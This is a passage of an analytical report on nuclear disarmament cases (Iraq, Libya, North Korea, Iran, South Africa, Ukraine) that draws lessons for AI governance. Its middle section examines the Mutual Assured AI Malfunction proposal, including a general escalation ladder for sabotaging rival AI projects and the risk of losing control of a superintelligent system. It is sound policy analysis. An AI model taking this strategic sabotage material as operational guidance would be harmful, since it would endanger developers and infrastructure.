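| Iraq | After 1991, an end to all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | An end to sanctions | UN and IAEA inspectors, with a gap from 1998 to 2002 | Bombed a reactor in 1981, invaded in 2003 |
| Libya | An end to its nuclear and chemical programmes | Trade and diplomatic relations | American, British and international inspectors | Sanctions, then air strikes during the 2011 uprising |
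| North Korea | A freeze on making plutonium, then dismantlement | Two power reactors, fuel oil, better relations | IAEA inspectors, until December 2002 | Considered a strike in 1994, later imposed sanctions |
| Iran | Limits on enriching uranium | Relief from sanctions | IAEA inspectors, with little access since June 2025 | Sanctions, sabotage, strikes in 2025 and 2026 |

### Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards on the reactor, but Israel expected Iraq to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

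Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret, and its programme grew from several hundred people to several thousand. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 Gulf War began, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

The ceasefire terms of the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. Inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme and supervised the destruction of most of the chemical weapons. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and undeclared chemical weapons on its own in 1991, and could not prove it afterwards. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month and later found only old chemical shells.

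### Libya

Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network but had assembled few of the centrifuges. Its envoys approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and in December Muammar Gaddafi renounced the nuclear weapons programme. The next month an American aircraft took away about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

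In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's bombing helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easy to invade.

### North Korea

In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The United States considered bombing the plutonium plants in 1994, but expected that to start a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

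Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the plants. In return, an American-led group would build two power reactors that were less suited to making bomb material and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until work on the first reactor was well advanced. The reactors fell years behind schedule.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which would have been a second route to a bomb. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause. It extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had been watching for eight years and tested a bomb in October 2006.

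### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. As Wasil and colleagues recount, sanctions followed, and in a 2015 deal with six powers Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to accept extensive inspections. In return, the six powers lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, objecting that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Iran kept complying at first, but began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened.

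By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing 264 kilograms of U-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

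A memorandum halted the fighting in June. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say* describes a plan to complete a full agreement within 60 days. The two sides soon disagreed over inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported two days later that the IAEA's head expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, but that Tehran said they could come only after a final deal.

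There is still no final deal with Iran. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in September, and that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The next day the agency asked for access to tunnels at Isfahan, where vehicles had been coming and going and Iran probably keeps its enriched uranium. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief insists the uranium will stay in the country. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, describe an American naval blockade and two governments that each expect the other to weaken first. Several of their sources think fighting could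 resume before diplomacy succeeds.

### Does force delay a programme or speed it up?

Force and sabotage have destroyed equipment. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the reactor never made any plutonium. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again. Around 2009, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges.

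The evidence that force speeds up a programme comes from how governments responded to attacks. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded that Iraq had no organised bomb programme before 1981 and that the Osirak strike prompted one. The strike also took away Iraq's easiest technical route to a bomb and pushed it onto a slower one. In April 2021, two days after an explosion damaged its main enrichment plant, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent.

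The effect of the attack can't be separated from the state's other motives in either case. Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, which was reason enough to want a bomb. Iran was negotiating a return to the 2015 deal when it raised its enrichment level, and may have wanted something to trade away.

The strikes of 2025 and 2026 are even harder to judge because they left inspectors unable to monitor the programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran is now closer to a bomb or further from one. Trump said in November that bombing was "the only answer" in the long term. The Arms Control Association counters that the war did not destroy the programme and that Iran still has nuclear material.

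Agreements also delayed weapons programs. The Agreed Framework kept North Korea's plutonium plants idle for eight years. The most complete success was in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had just lost a war, so inspectors could go almost anywhere, and they took apart what the bombing had missed.

### Are states punished for disarming?

Libya is the usual example of a state that was attacked after disarming. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later the countries that had welcomed the decision helped to overthrow him. Iraq had also disarmed before the 2003 invasion. Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States reimposed sanctions. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and no country has attacked it since. A government deciding whether to disarm could reasonably notice the pattern, particularly alongside the case of Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet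 nuclear weapons on its territory and was later invaded by Russia.

Each case has another explanation, however. NATO intervened in Libya because of the uprising, and Gaddafi might well have had no bomb by 2011 even if he had kept trying. Giving up the programme also brought him several years of trade and diplomatic acceptance. Iraq had disarmed without convincing others, and it was invaded over weapons they believed it still had. Iran had gone far beyond the 2015 limits by the time Israel and the United States bombed it. North Korea's artillery had already deterred the United States from attacking in 1994, twelve years before the North's first nuclear test. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned nuclear programmes, and nobody attacked them for it.

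The cases show that promises made in return for disarmament can be short-lived, though not that disarming causes an attack. An American president could drop the 2015 Iran deal after three years, and Libya's bargain did not cover a civil war. Later governments' beliefs about these cases also matter more than historians' judgments, and North Korea concluded in 2011 that disarming had left Libya open to attack.

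### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose making the threat of sabotage a permanent restraint on the most advanced AI. They warn that a country that alone developed superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would therefore disable any such project before it was finished, and that no country would try because it would know this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

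The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Hackers or bribed insiders could then quietly spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would follow, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, unlike mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls and which threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It was written in September 2025, between the two rounds of strikes. The proposal depends on four conditions, and critics have disputed each of them.

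**Visibility.** Rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project in time to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy now, because one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would let a spy into most AI companies. Critics answer that poor intelligence could lead to an attack on a harmless project, or that a sudden advance could go undetected. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, and that MAIM would reduce them by pressing countries to accept inspections. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a mistaken estimate does more damage when the policy is to strike first.

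The condition also conflicts with protecting model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a project's security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival states. Companies have little reason to aim for that, and a gap left open for one intelligence service may let in others.

Large data centres cannot be hidden and cannot withstand missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Developers might instead spread training over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better chips and methods will make any such deterrence temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and want deterrence only to provide some years to build a verification system.

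**Attribution.** Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer may not know that anyone sabotaged one, let alone who. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted this as a weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a sabotaged project stops even if its owner can't identify the attacker. But they also say that a state can use early, limited attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. That signal fails if the victim takes the attack for a software fault or blames the wrong country.

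Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. AI advances gradually, so a developer could expand in steps that are each too small to justify a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one line, which a country would cross when its AI systems began designing their successors without human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before the United States retaliated. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that AI systems designing their successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

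### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem. A country that gives up its project loses it, and a country whose project is sabotaged also loses it, so the threat adds little reason to stop. Suppose that success is worth *G*, that being sabotaged costs *C* more than stopping voluntarily, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. Racing is worthwhile if

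(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*, or *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

With invented values of 100 for *G* and 10 for *C*, a country should race unless sabotage is more than 91 percent likely to work. If sabotage also brought wider losses and *C* rose to 100, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. A threat limited to spoiling training runs must therefore be almost certain to succeed, while a threat of wider losses brings the countries closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would help even if it failed to deter, because a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

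In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and if it did, 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. Together, these give a probability of about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and changing each of them to 80 percent would double the result. Still, they show that the regime depends on all three steps happening, even though its proponents call it the default.

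### What the nuclear cases add

States have detected weapons programmes less reliably than MAIM requires. Before 1991 American intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites, and in 2003 it reported weapons programmes that no longer existed. A large data centre is easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant, but finding it does not reveal what is being trained there. Iran's case also shows that an attack can end inspections, so a country that strikes once may know less when deciding whether to strike again.

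Iraq replaced one conspicuous reactor with many hidden sites, and Iran's uranium fits in canisters that a few trucks could carry. A site with 100,000 AI chips is like the reactor in that it cannot move, and its owner might wait years for replacement chips. The weights of a finished model are more like the uranium but are easier to copy and hide, so to work, sabotage has to happen before training ends. Attacks on large sites would also encourage developers to disperse their chips sooner.

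The nuclear cases support MAIM least on escalation. Israel's strikes in 1981 and 2007 hit countries that were in no position to retaliate. North Korea could retaliate, and the United States held back from striking it. Iran answered the 2026 attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and Nakhoul and Irish report that Trump has since avoided more bombing partly for fear of reprisals against Gulf energy plants. China could do far more harm than North Korea or Iran. The closest precedent is from the early 1960s, when American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention. They did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

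Covert sabotage has a better record. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them within about a year. To hold back a rival's AI for longer, a government would have to repeat such attacks against engineers who were looking for them, or escalate to ones the victim could not ignore. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows how a country would react to an attack on its AI infrastructure, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

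## Why did South Africa give up its bombs before majority rule?

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Its white minority government built and dismantled six bombs in secret, and told the world only afterwards. Nobody bombed or invaded the country to make it disarm. The government dismantled the bombs in the last years of apartheid, the system of racial rule that denied black South Africans the vote, while it moved towards a settlement with its main opponent, the African National Congress (ANC).

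### From six bombs to none

South African scientists began secret work on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining, and in 1974 the prime minister redirected it towards weapons. The fullest account of what followed is the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the inspectors who later examined the programme. By late 1979, a pilot plant near Pretoria had enriched enough uranium for one device, intended only for a demonstration test. Armscor, the state arms company, then built five more that an aircraft could drop, and had made the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh when production stopped.

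In September 1989, the month he became president, F. W. de Klerk told senior advisers that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the bombs, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999). He appointed a committee of experts, but Waldo Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, recalled that its members discussed how to carry out the decision, not whether to.

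| Date | Weapons programme | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | | Cuba agrees to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa from Namibia |
| September 1989 | De Klerk tells advisers the bombs must go | De Klerk becomes president |
| November 1989 | The government stops production and approves dismantling | The Berlin Wall falls |
| February 1990 | The enrichment plant closes on the 1st; de Klerk signs the order to dismantle on the 26th | De Klerk lifts the ban on the ANC on the 2nd; Nelson Mandela leaves prison on the 11th |
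| July 1990 | Dismantling begins | |
| July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | |
| September 1991 | Armscor returns the last bomb uranium on the 6th; safeguards begin on the 16th | |
| March 1993 | De Klerk discloses the programme | Talks on a new constitution are under way |
| April 1994 | | The ANC wins the first election open to all races |

De Klerk had technicians dismantle the bombs one at a time, which left South Africa with a working weapon until they took apart the last one. They could have worked faster by first removing half of every bomb. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist, audited the work for de Klerk.

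South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1991) records a letter from the American government, one of the treaty's depositaries, stating that South Africa had deposited its instrument of accession in Washington that day. Some histories say June, perhaps because President Bush's *Statement on South Africa's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1991) was issued on 28 June to welcome the decision to join. Armscor was therefore still returning uranium from the bombs eight weeks after South Africa had joined the treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

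### Why disarm?

De Klerk said publicly that the threat had gone. South Africa had planned to use its bombs to get Western help if Soviet-backed forces invaded, not to win a war. It would first reveal them privately to Western governments, and if those governments still did not help, it would announce them publicly or test one. By 1989 an invasion was very unlikely, because Cuba had agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) also mentions the fall of the Berlin Wall and the collapse of Soviet communism, but these came too late to have prompted the decision. The wall fell two months after de Klerk spoke to his advisers, and the Soviet Union still existed when South Africa finished dismantling its bombs.

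Babbage (2004) objects in *White Elephants* that a smaller threat explains why South Africa could do without the bombs but not why it destroyed them. Keeping them would have been cheap. Officials said the programme cost no more than 70 million rand a year. The ANC doubted this because the Atomic Energy Corporation's budget had reached 980 million rand.

The government also wanted international acceptance. The de Klerk Foundation recounts that the foreign minister, Pik Botha, urged the new president to repair relations with the world by releasing Mandela, scrapping the bombs and joining the treaty. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined. But Babbage argues that apartheid, not the bomb, had isolated South Africa, so ending apartheid would have been enough.

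A book chapter on the case, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, suggests an answer to that objection. It argues that South Africa refused for years to sign the treaty because its leaders expected to go on being punished for apartheid even if they signed. Once de Klerk had decided to end apartheid, signing could bring some reward. The United States may also have applied direct pressure. Babbage cites a claim that it threatened to treat South Africa as a "hostile nation" unless it disarmed, but most of the evidence comes from one ANC spy, Renfrew Christie.

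Babbage herself argues that de Klerk wanted to restrict what a future ANC government could do. She borrows the idea from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies join human rights treaties partly to bind whoever governs next. A departing government gives up little by making such a promise, because its successor has to live with the restriction. Babbage points out that de Klerk acted within weeks of taking office, though South Africa could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty later. The ANC had received support from Libya and the Palestine Liberation Organization, and some foreign governments feared it would share nuclear technology. After disclosing the programme, de Klerk told reporters that South Africa would "never be able to get the nuclear device again" because of the treaty's inspections. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* also argues that the leadership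 dismantled the arsenal rather than hand it to Mandela's party.

De Klerk denied that the government disarmed to keep the bomb out of the ANC's hands, according to The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons*. According to South African History Online, most of the others involved also denied it, and the surviving records do not confirm it. The denials and the lack of confirmation are weak evidence against the motive, because politicians who had to negotiate with the ANC could hardly admit to it, and the government destroyed many of the records.

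The government's actions are better evidence, and they only partly support Babbage. Any government that wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state had to destroy all its bombs. Burning the blueprints also helped to hide the programme. De Klerk's government left its successor the enriched uranium, which is the hardest part of a bomb to make. If it had mainly feared the ANC, it would have had good reason to sell the uranium abroad or dilute all of it. Newspapers reported attempts to sell it before the 1994 election, which would fit Babbage's account, but no sale took place.

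Babbage also assumes that the National Party, which had ruled since 1948, expected to have no part in the next government. But de Klerk negotiated a power-sharing government and became one of its deputy presidents.

Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute the decision to domestic and regional causes, and *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* adds de Klerk's moral dislike of nuclear weapons and fading support for the programme among officials and scientists. All these motives favoured disarmament, so nobody can say how much each one mattered. The wish for acceptance is the best documented. Binding the ANC is a plausible but unproven reason for the hurry.

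### The ANC's position

The ANC had opposed nuclear weapons since before South Africa had any. *The ANC and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2024) traces this position to protest meetings in the 1950s. In a 1958 report, the ANC regretted that the great powers had not agreed to prohibit nuclear weapons. In exile, it collected evidence of the government's nuclear work and passed it to the United Nations. On 3 August 1977 its president, Oliver Tambo, announced that South Africa was about to test a bomb. Moscow gave Washington the same warning three days later, and Tambo had probably got his information from the Soviet Union.

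Christie had used electricity records to estimate how much uranium the government could enrich, and went to prison for seven years. His confession, which a judge read aloud in court, included advice on how to bomb the Koeberg nuclear power station. The ANC suspected that Koeberg would make plutonium for weapons. In December 1982, before the reactors had any fuel, an employee planted four mines there for the ANC, which delayed the station by about 18 months.

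When de Klerk disclosed the bombs in 1993, the ANC welcomed the speech but suspected a cover-up. Its main complaint was about who would make the remaining decisions. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993), which an ANC official co-wrote, explains that the party saw the disposal of the uranium as part of a wider effort to keep state assets from an elected government. It wanted a government of national unity to decide, and warned foreign governments against buying the uranium without its approval.

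Some foreign officials took this to mean that the ANC could not be trusted with nuclear material. News reports claimed it would sell uranium to Cuba or the Palestinians to repay old debts. The ANC blamed the government's intelligence services for these stories. Its objection was reasonable in any case, because a party can oppose nuclear weapons and still object when an unelected government disposes of a valuable national asset months before an election.

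Few people in the ANC regretted losing the bombs. Joe Modise, later the defence minister, was an exception and said "we wanted a bomb for Africa", but Mandela agreed that nuclear weapons had no place in South Africa's future. In 1995 his government helped to persuade other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and the next year it supported a treaty to make Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. This record suggests the fears about the ANC were exaggerated, though nobody can know what it would have done if it had inherited six working bombs.

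### What secrecy gained and cost

Secrecy let de Klerk disarm without a public fight while he was negotiating the end of white rule. It also preserved whatever deterrent value the bombs had until they were gone. South Africa could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without admitting it had built bombs, because the treaty did not require new members to declare past programmes.

South Africa's secrecy about the bombs led to mistrust. Inspectors arrived in November 1991 and spent 16 months checking the country's uranium inventory without being officially told that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from bombs. In 1992 their calculations of how much uranium the plants should have produced did not match what South Africa had declared. That October they found equipment for nuclear experiments in an abandoned building. The press meanwhile alleged that South Africa was hiding uranium, and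 Babbage thinks de Klerk might never have disclosed the programme without those reports.

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, the day before he spoke to parliament. Destroying the designs made the bombs harder to copy, but the loss of other papers made it harder to check what the government had done.

The inspectors had to reconstruct the programme's history from the records and parts that survived. They read thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant and concluded that its output was consistent with the declared amount. They traced the bomb uranium from the plant to Armscor and back, and compared identification numbers on surviving parts with the log books kept for each weapon. But nobody had recorded how the demonstration device was dismantled. Nor had anyone recorded how much natural and depleted uranium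 the programme had used, because staff thought of it as ordinary metal.

By September 1993 the inspectors had made 22 visits to South Africa, and the government had let them into every site they asked to see. They reported "no indication" that any sensitive parts remained usable. The IAEA later pointed out that it had worded this finding carefully. No inspector could have proved the stronger claim that nothing remained.

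Inspectors could not account for the knowledge of the roughly 1,000 people who had worked on the programme over the years, many of whom lost their jobs when it ended. In 1994 a group of dismissed staff threatened to reveal secrets unless they received more severance pay. South Africa had made it a crime in 1993 for its citizens to help anyone build nuclear weapons, but it had nothing like the paid civilian work that foreign governments were arranging for former Soviet weapons scientists. In 2004 South African police found part of an enrichment plant packed in shipping containers at an engineering works south of Johannesburg. A. Q. Khan's network had ordered it for Libya, and some of the businessmen involved had once supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme.

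### The uranium that stayed

Each bomb used 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so seven cores would have held roughly 350 to 420 kilograms. The Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to keep the uranium to make medical isotopes in Safari-1, a research reactor that the United States had supplied under Atoms for Peace. It estimated that selling the uranium would bring in 15 million rand once, while isotopes would earn 400 to 500 million over ten years. The isotope estimate was for revenue, not profit, and came from the organisation that wanted to keep the uranium, but the isotope business did become a success.

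Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* estimates that the country now has between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Even 100 kilograms would be enough for one bomb of the old design if all of it were of weapon quality. IAEA inspectors would probably notice if the uranium went missing, but perhaps only after the government had made bomb parts from it. Theft is also a risk. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, where South Africa stores the uranium, but they did not reach it.

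South Africa no longer has an enrichment plant, but it still claims the right to build one. ANC governments have held that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's right to peaceful nuclear technology includes enrichment, and they have resisted American requests to hand over the uranium. They see little reason for countries that kept their promises to accept new restrictions while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. South Africa's disarmament is therefore less final than the destruction of six bombs suggests. It would have to break or leave the treaty to build another, but it still has the uranium and would not have to start from nothing.

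### Removing an option from a successor

A company or government about to lose control of a frontier model could likewise delete it, or sign an agreement that bound whoever came next. This might be prudent if the successor was likely to misuse the model, or self-serving if the aim was to deny a rival something the outgoing holder had enjoyed. It could easily be both, as it may have been in South Africa. De Klerk's government at least gave up its bombs more than two years before the election. A developer that used a dangerous model until its last day in charge and then deleted it would have a weaker claim to be acting for everyone's safety. The ANC's complaint would apply in either case, because the people who had to live with the decision would have had no part in it.

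Deleting a model would also be harder to verify than South Africa's disarmament, and easier to reverse. Inspectors counted something as destroyed only if restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than building a new one. A deleted model meets that test only if every copy is gone, which a developer cannot prove. In South Africa, inspectors could compare what the plant had made with what Armscor returned, but with a model they would have no known total of copies to check against.

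Replacing a bomb was slow because South Africa had to spend years building an enrichment plant, and then normally finished only about one bomb every 18 months. Developers already know in general how to train a frontier model, and matching a deleted one would take less computing power each year. The chips are the counterpart of South Africa's uranium. A developer that deleted its best model but kept its data centres would leave its successor most of what is needed to train another, unless it also sold the chips or put them under outside monitoring.

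## What did Ukraine receive for the Soviet weapons on its soil?

Ukraine bargained for two years over weapons that Moscow had built and could still launch, whereas South Africa destroyed its own bombs without first agreeing what it would get in return. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range (strategic) nuclear weapons were in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 shorter-range (tactical) ones. Pifer, who took part in the talks as an American diplomat, gives the main account of them in *The Trilateral Process* (2011).

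### Who had the weapons?

People disagree about whether Ukraine ever had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal to give up, usually because they mean different things by "had".

Ukrainian troops had physical possession of the stored warheads. American officials assumed that Russians guarded the bunkers until autumn 1993, when Ukrainian officials told them that Ukrainians did. Russian officials confirmed this and seemed fairly relaxed about it, because officers on both sides had served together, but the Russians had still removed the warheads' firing devices. Historians disagree about the details. *The Disintegration of the USSR*, a book forum by Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), discusses the work of the historian Mariana Budjeryn, who thinks a Russian directorate controlled the bunkers.

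Legal ownership of the weapons stayed in dispute. Ukraine argued that, as a successor to the Soviet Union, it was as entitled to them as Russia was. Russia answered that a country that owned nuclear weapons could not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear state, and the treaty has no category for temporary owners. American diplomats avoided the question of ownership but insisted that Ukraine had a right to the value of the uranium in the warheads. Russia came to treat the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian, which spared it the cost of scrapping them.

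Moscow kept operational control. Under an agreement of December 1991, the Russian president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use the weapons, and the Russian and Ukrainian governments later said that neither could launch the missiles in Ukraine alone. Budjeryn found that Ukraine's veto was weak. President Leonid Kravchuk asked specialists for a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but it proved infeasible. According to Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn concluded that the veto depended on whether the general commanding the missiles would consult Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to take control of the weapons, but it had not done so.

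Ukraine could maintain only part of the arsenal. It built one of the two missile types on its territory, but it had no warhead factory or test site. Soon after independence, senior missile officers told Ukrainian ministries that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and that the tritium that boosts their explosive power decays. Pifer puts the cost of an independent force at billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. Ukraine also relied on Russian specialists to keep the warheads safe. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) uses Ukrainian archives to show that the country's leaders worried about this dependence, which Russia might have used as leverage.

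### From Lisbon to Budapest

Ukraine gave up the tactical warheads first and got nothing for them at the time. Kravchuk stopped the shipments in March 1992 because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons, then resumed them when Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. In early May he told reporters that about half the warheads had gone, and the next day he announced that nearly all had.

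The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to the 1991 START treaty in place of the Soviet Union. It also committed the last three to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, separately promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on Ukrainian soil within seven years. After that, Ukraine argued mainly about the terms for giving them up.

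In September 1993 Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a deal, but it collapsed almost immediately. Kravchuk's critics said he had given up too much. His adviser reportedly deleted the word "all" from Ukraine's promise to hand over all the weapons, and Ukrainian and Russian officials disagree about whether he did so before or after the negotiators finished the text. In November Ukraine's parliament ratified START on the condition that Ukraine would have to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads. By then the United States had decided to join the negotiations directly.

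The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), signed by the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine, made the exchange simultaneous. Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads, about a tenth of its strategic warheads. Russia's atomic ministry could not afford to start production, so the United States advanced it $60 million, to be deducted from later payments for Russian uranium.

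The presidents put two further terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend at home. Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads, a promise he did not want other former Soviet republics to hear about.

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT and received security assurances, which are political pledges to respect or support a country's security. The last trains carrying warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, and the country destroyed its last missile silo in 2001.

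| What Ukraine got | From whom | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, for the uranium in the strategic warheads | Russia | The equivalent of the warheads' uranium, less processing costs | It arrived while the warheads were leaving |
| Debt relief, for the uranium in the tactical warheads | Russia | $400 million to $520 million | A dispute threatened the last warhead shipments, but the two sides settled it |
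| Money for dismantling | United States | At least $175 million | The United States had committed almost $400 million by April 1996 |
| Security assurances | United States, Russia and Britain | Pledges of restraint and consultation | Russia broke them in 2014 and 2022 |

The figure of almost $400 million comes from a White House fact sheet reproduced with US Department of State Dispatch's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994). Ukraine also gained much that was not in the documents, becoming one of the largest recipients of American aid in the late 1990s and forming a partnership with NATO.

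### Why the assurances were not a promise of defence

In the Budapest Memorandum, published by the United Nations as *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to "respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They also promised not to attack Ukraine or coerce it economically, but none of them promised to stop the others from doing so. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three would seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. For any other breach, they promised only to consult.

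Ukraine had asked for a binding treaty with stronger guarantees, and its negotiators knew they had not got one. Neither President Bush nor President Clinton wanted to put a treaty before the Senate. American officials kept the word "guarantee" for allies such as NATO members and offered Ukraine "assurances". Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word was meant in the weaker sense of "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed.

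Budjeryn seems to have described the memorandum's legal force in different ways. In an interview with Giacomo (2022), *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, she said its guarantees were not legally binding. The title of Pankieiev's later interview with her states the opposite: *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*. Even if the memorandum were legally binding, its text would not have obliged anyone to defend Ukraine.

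### Belarus and Kazakhstan

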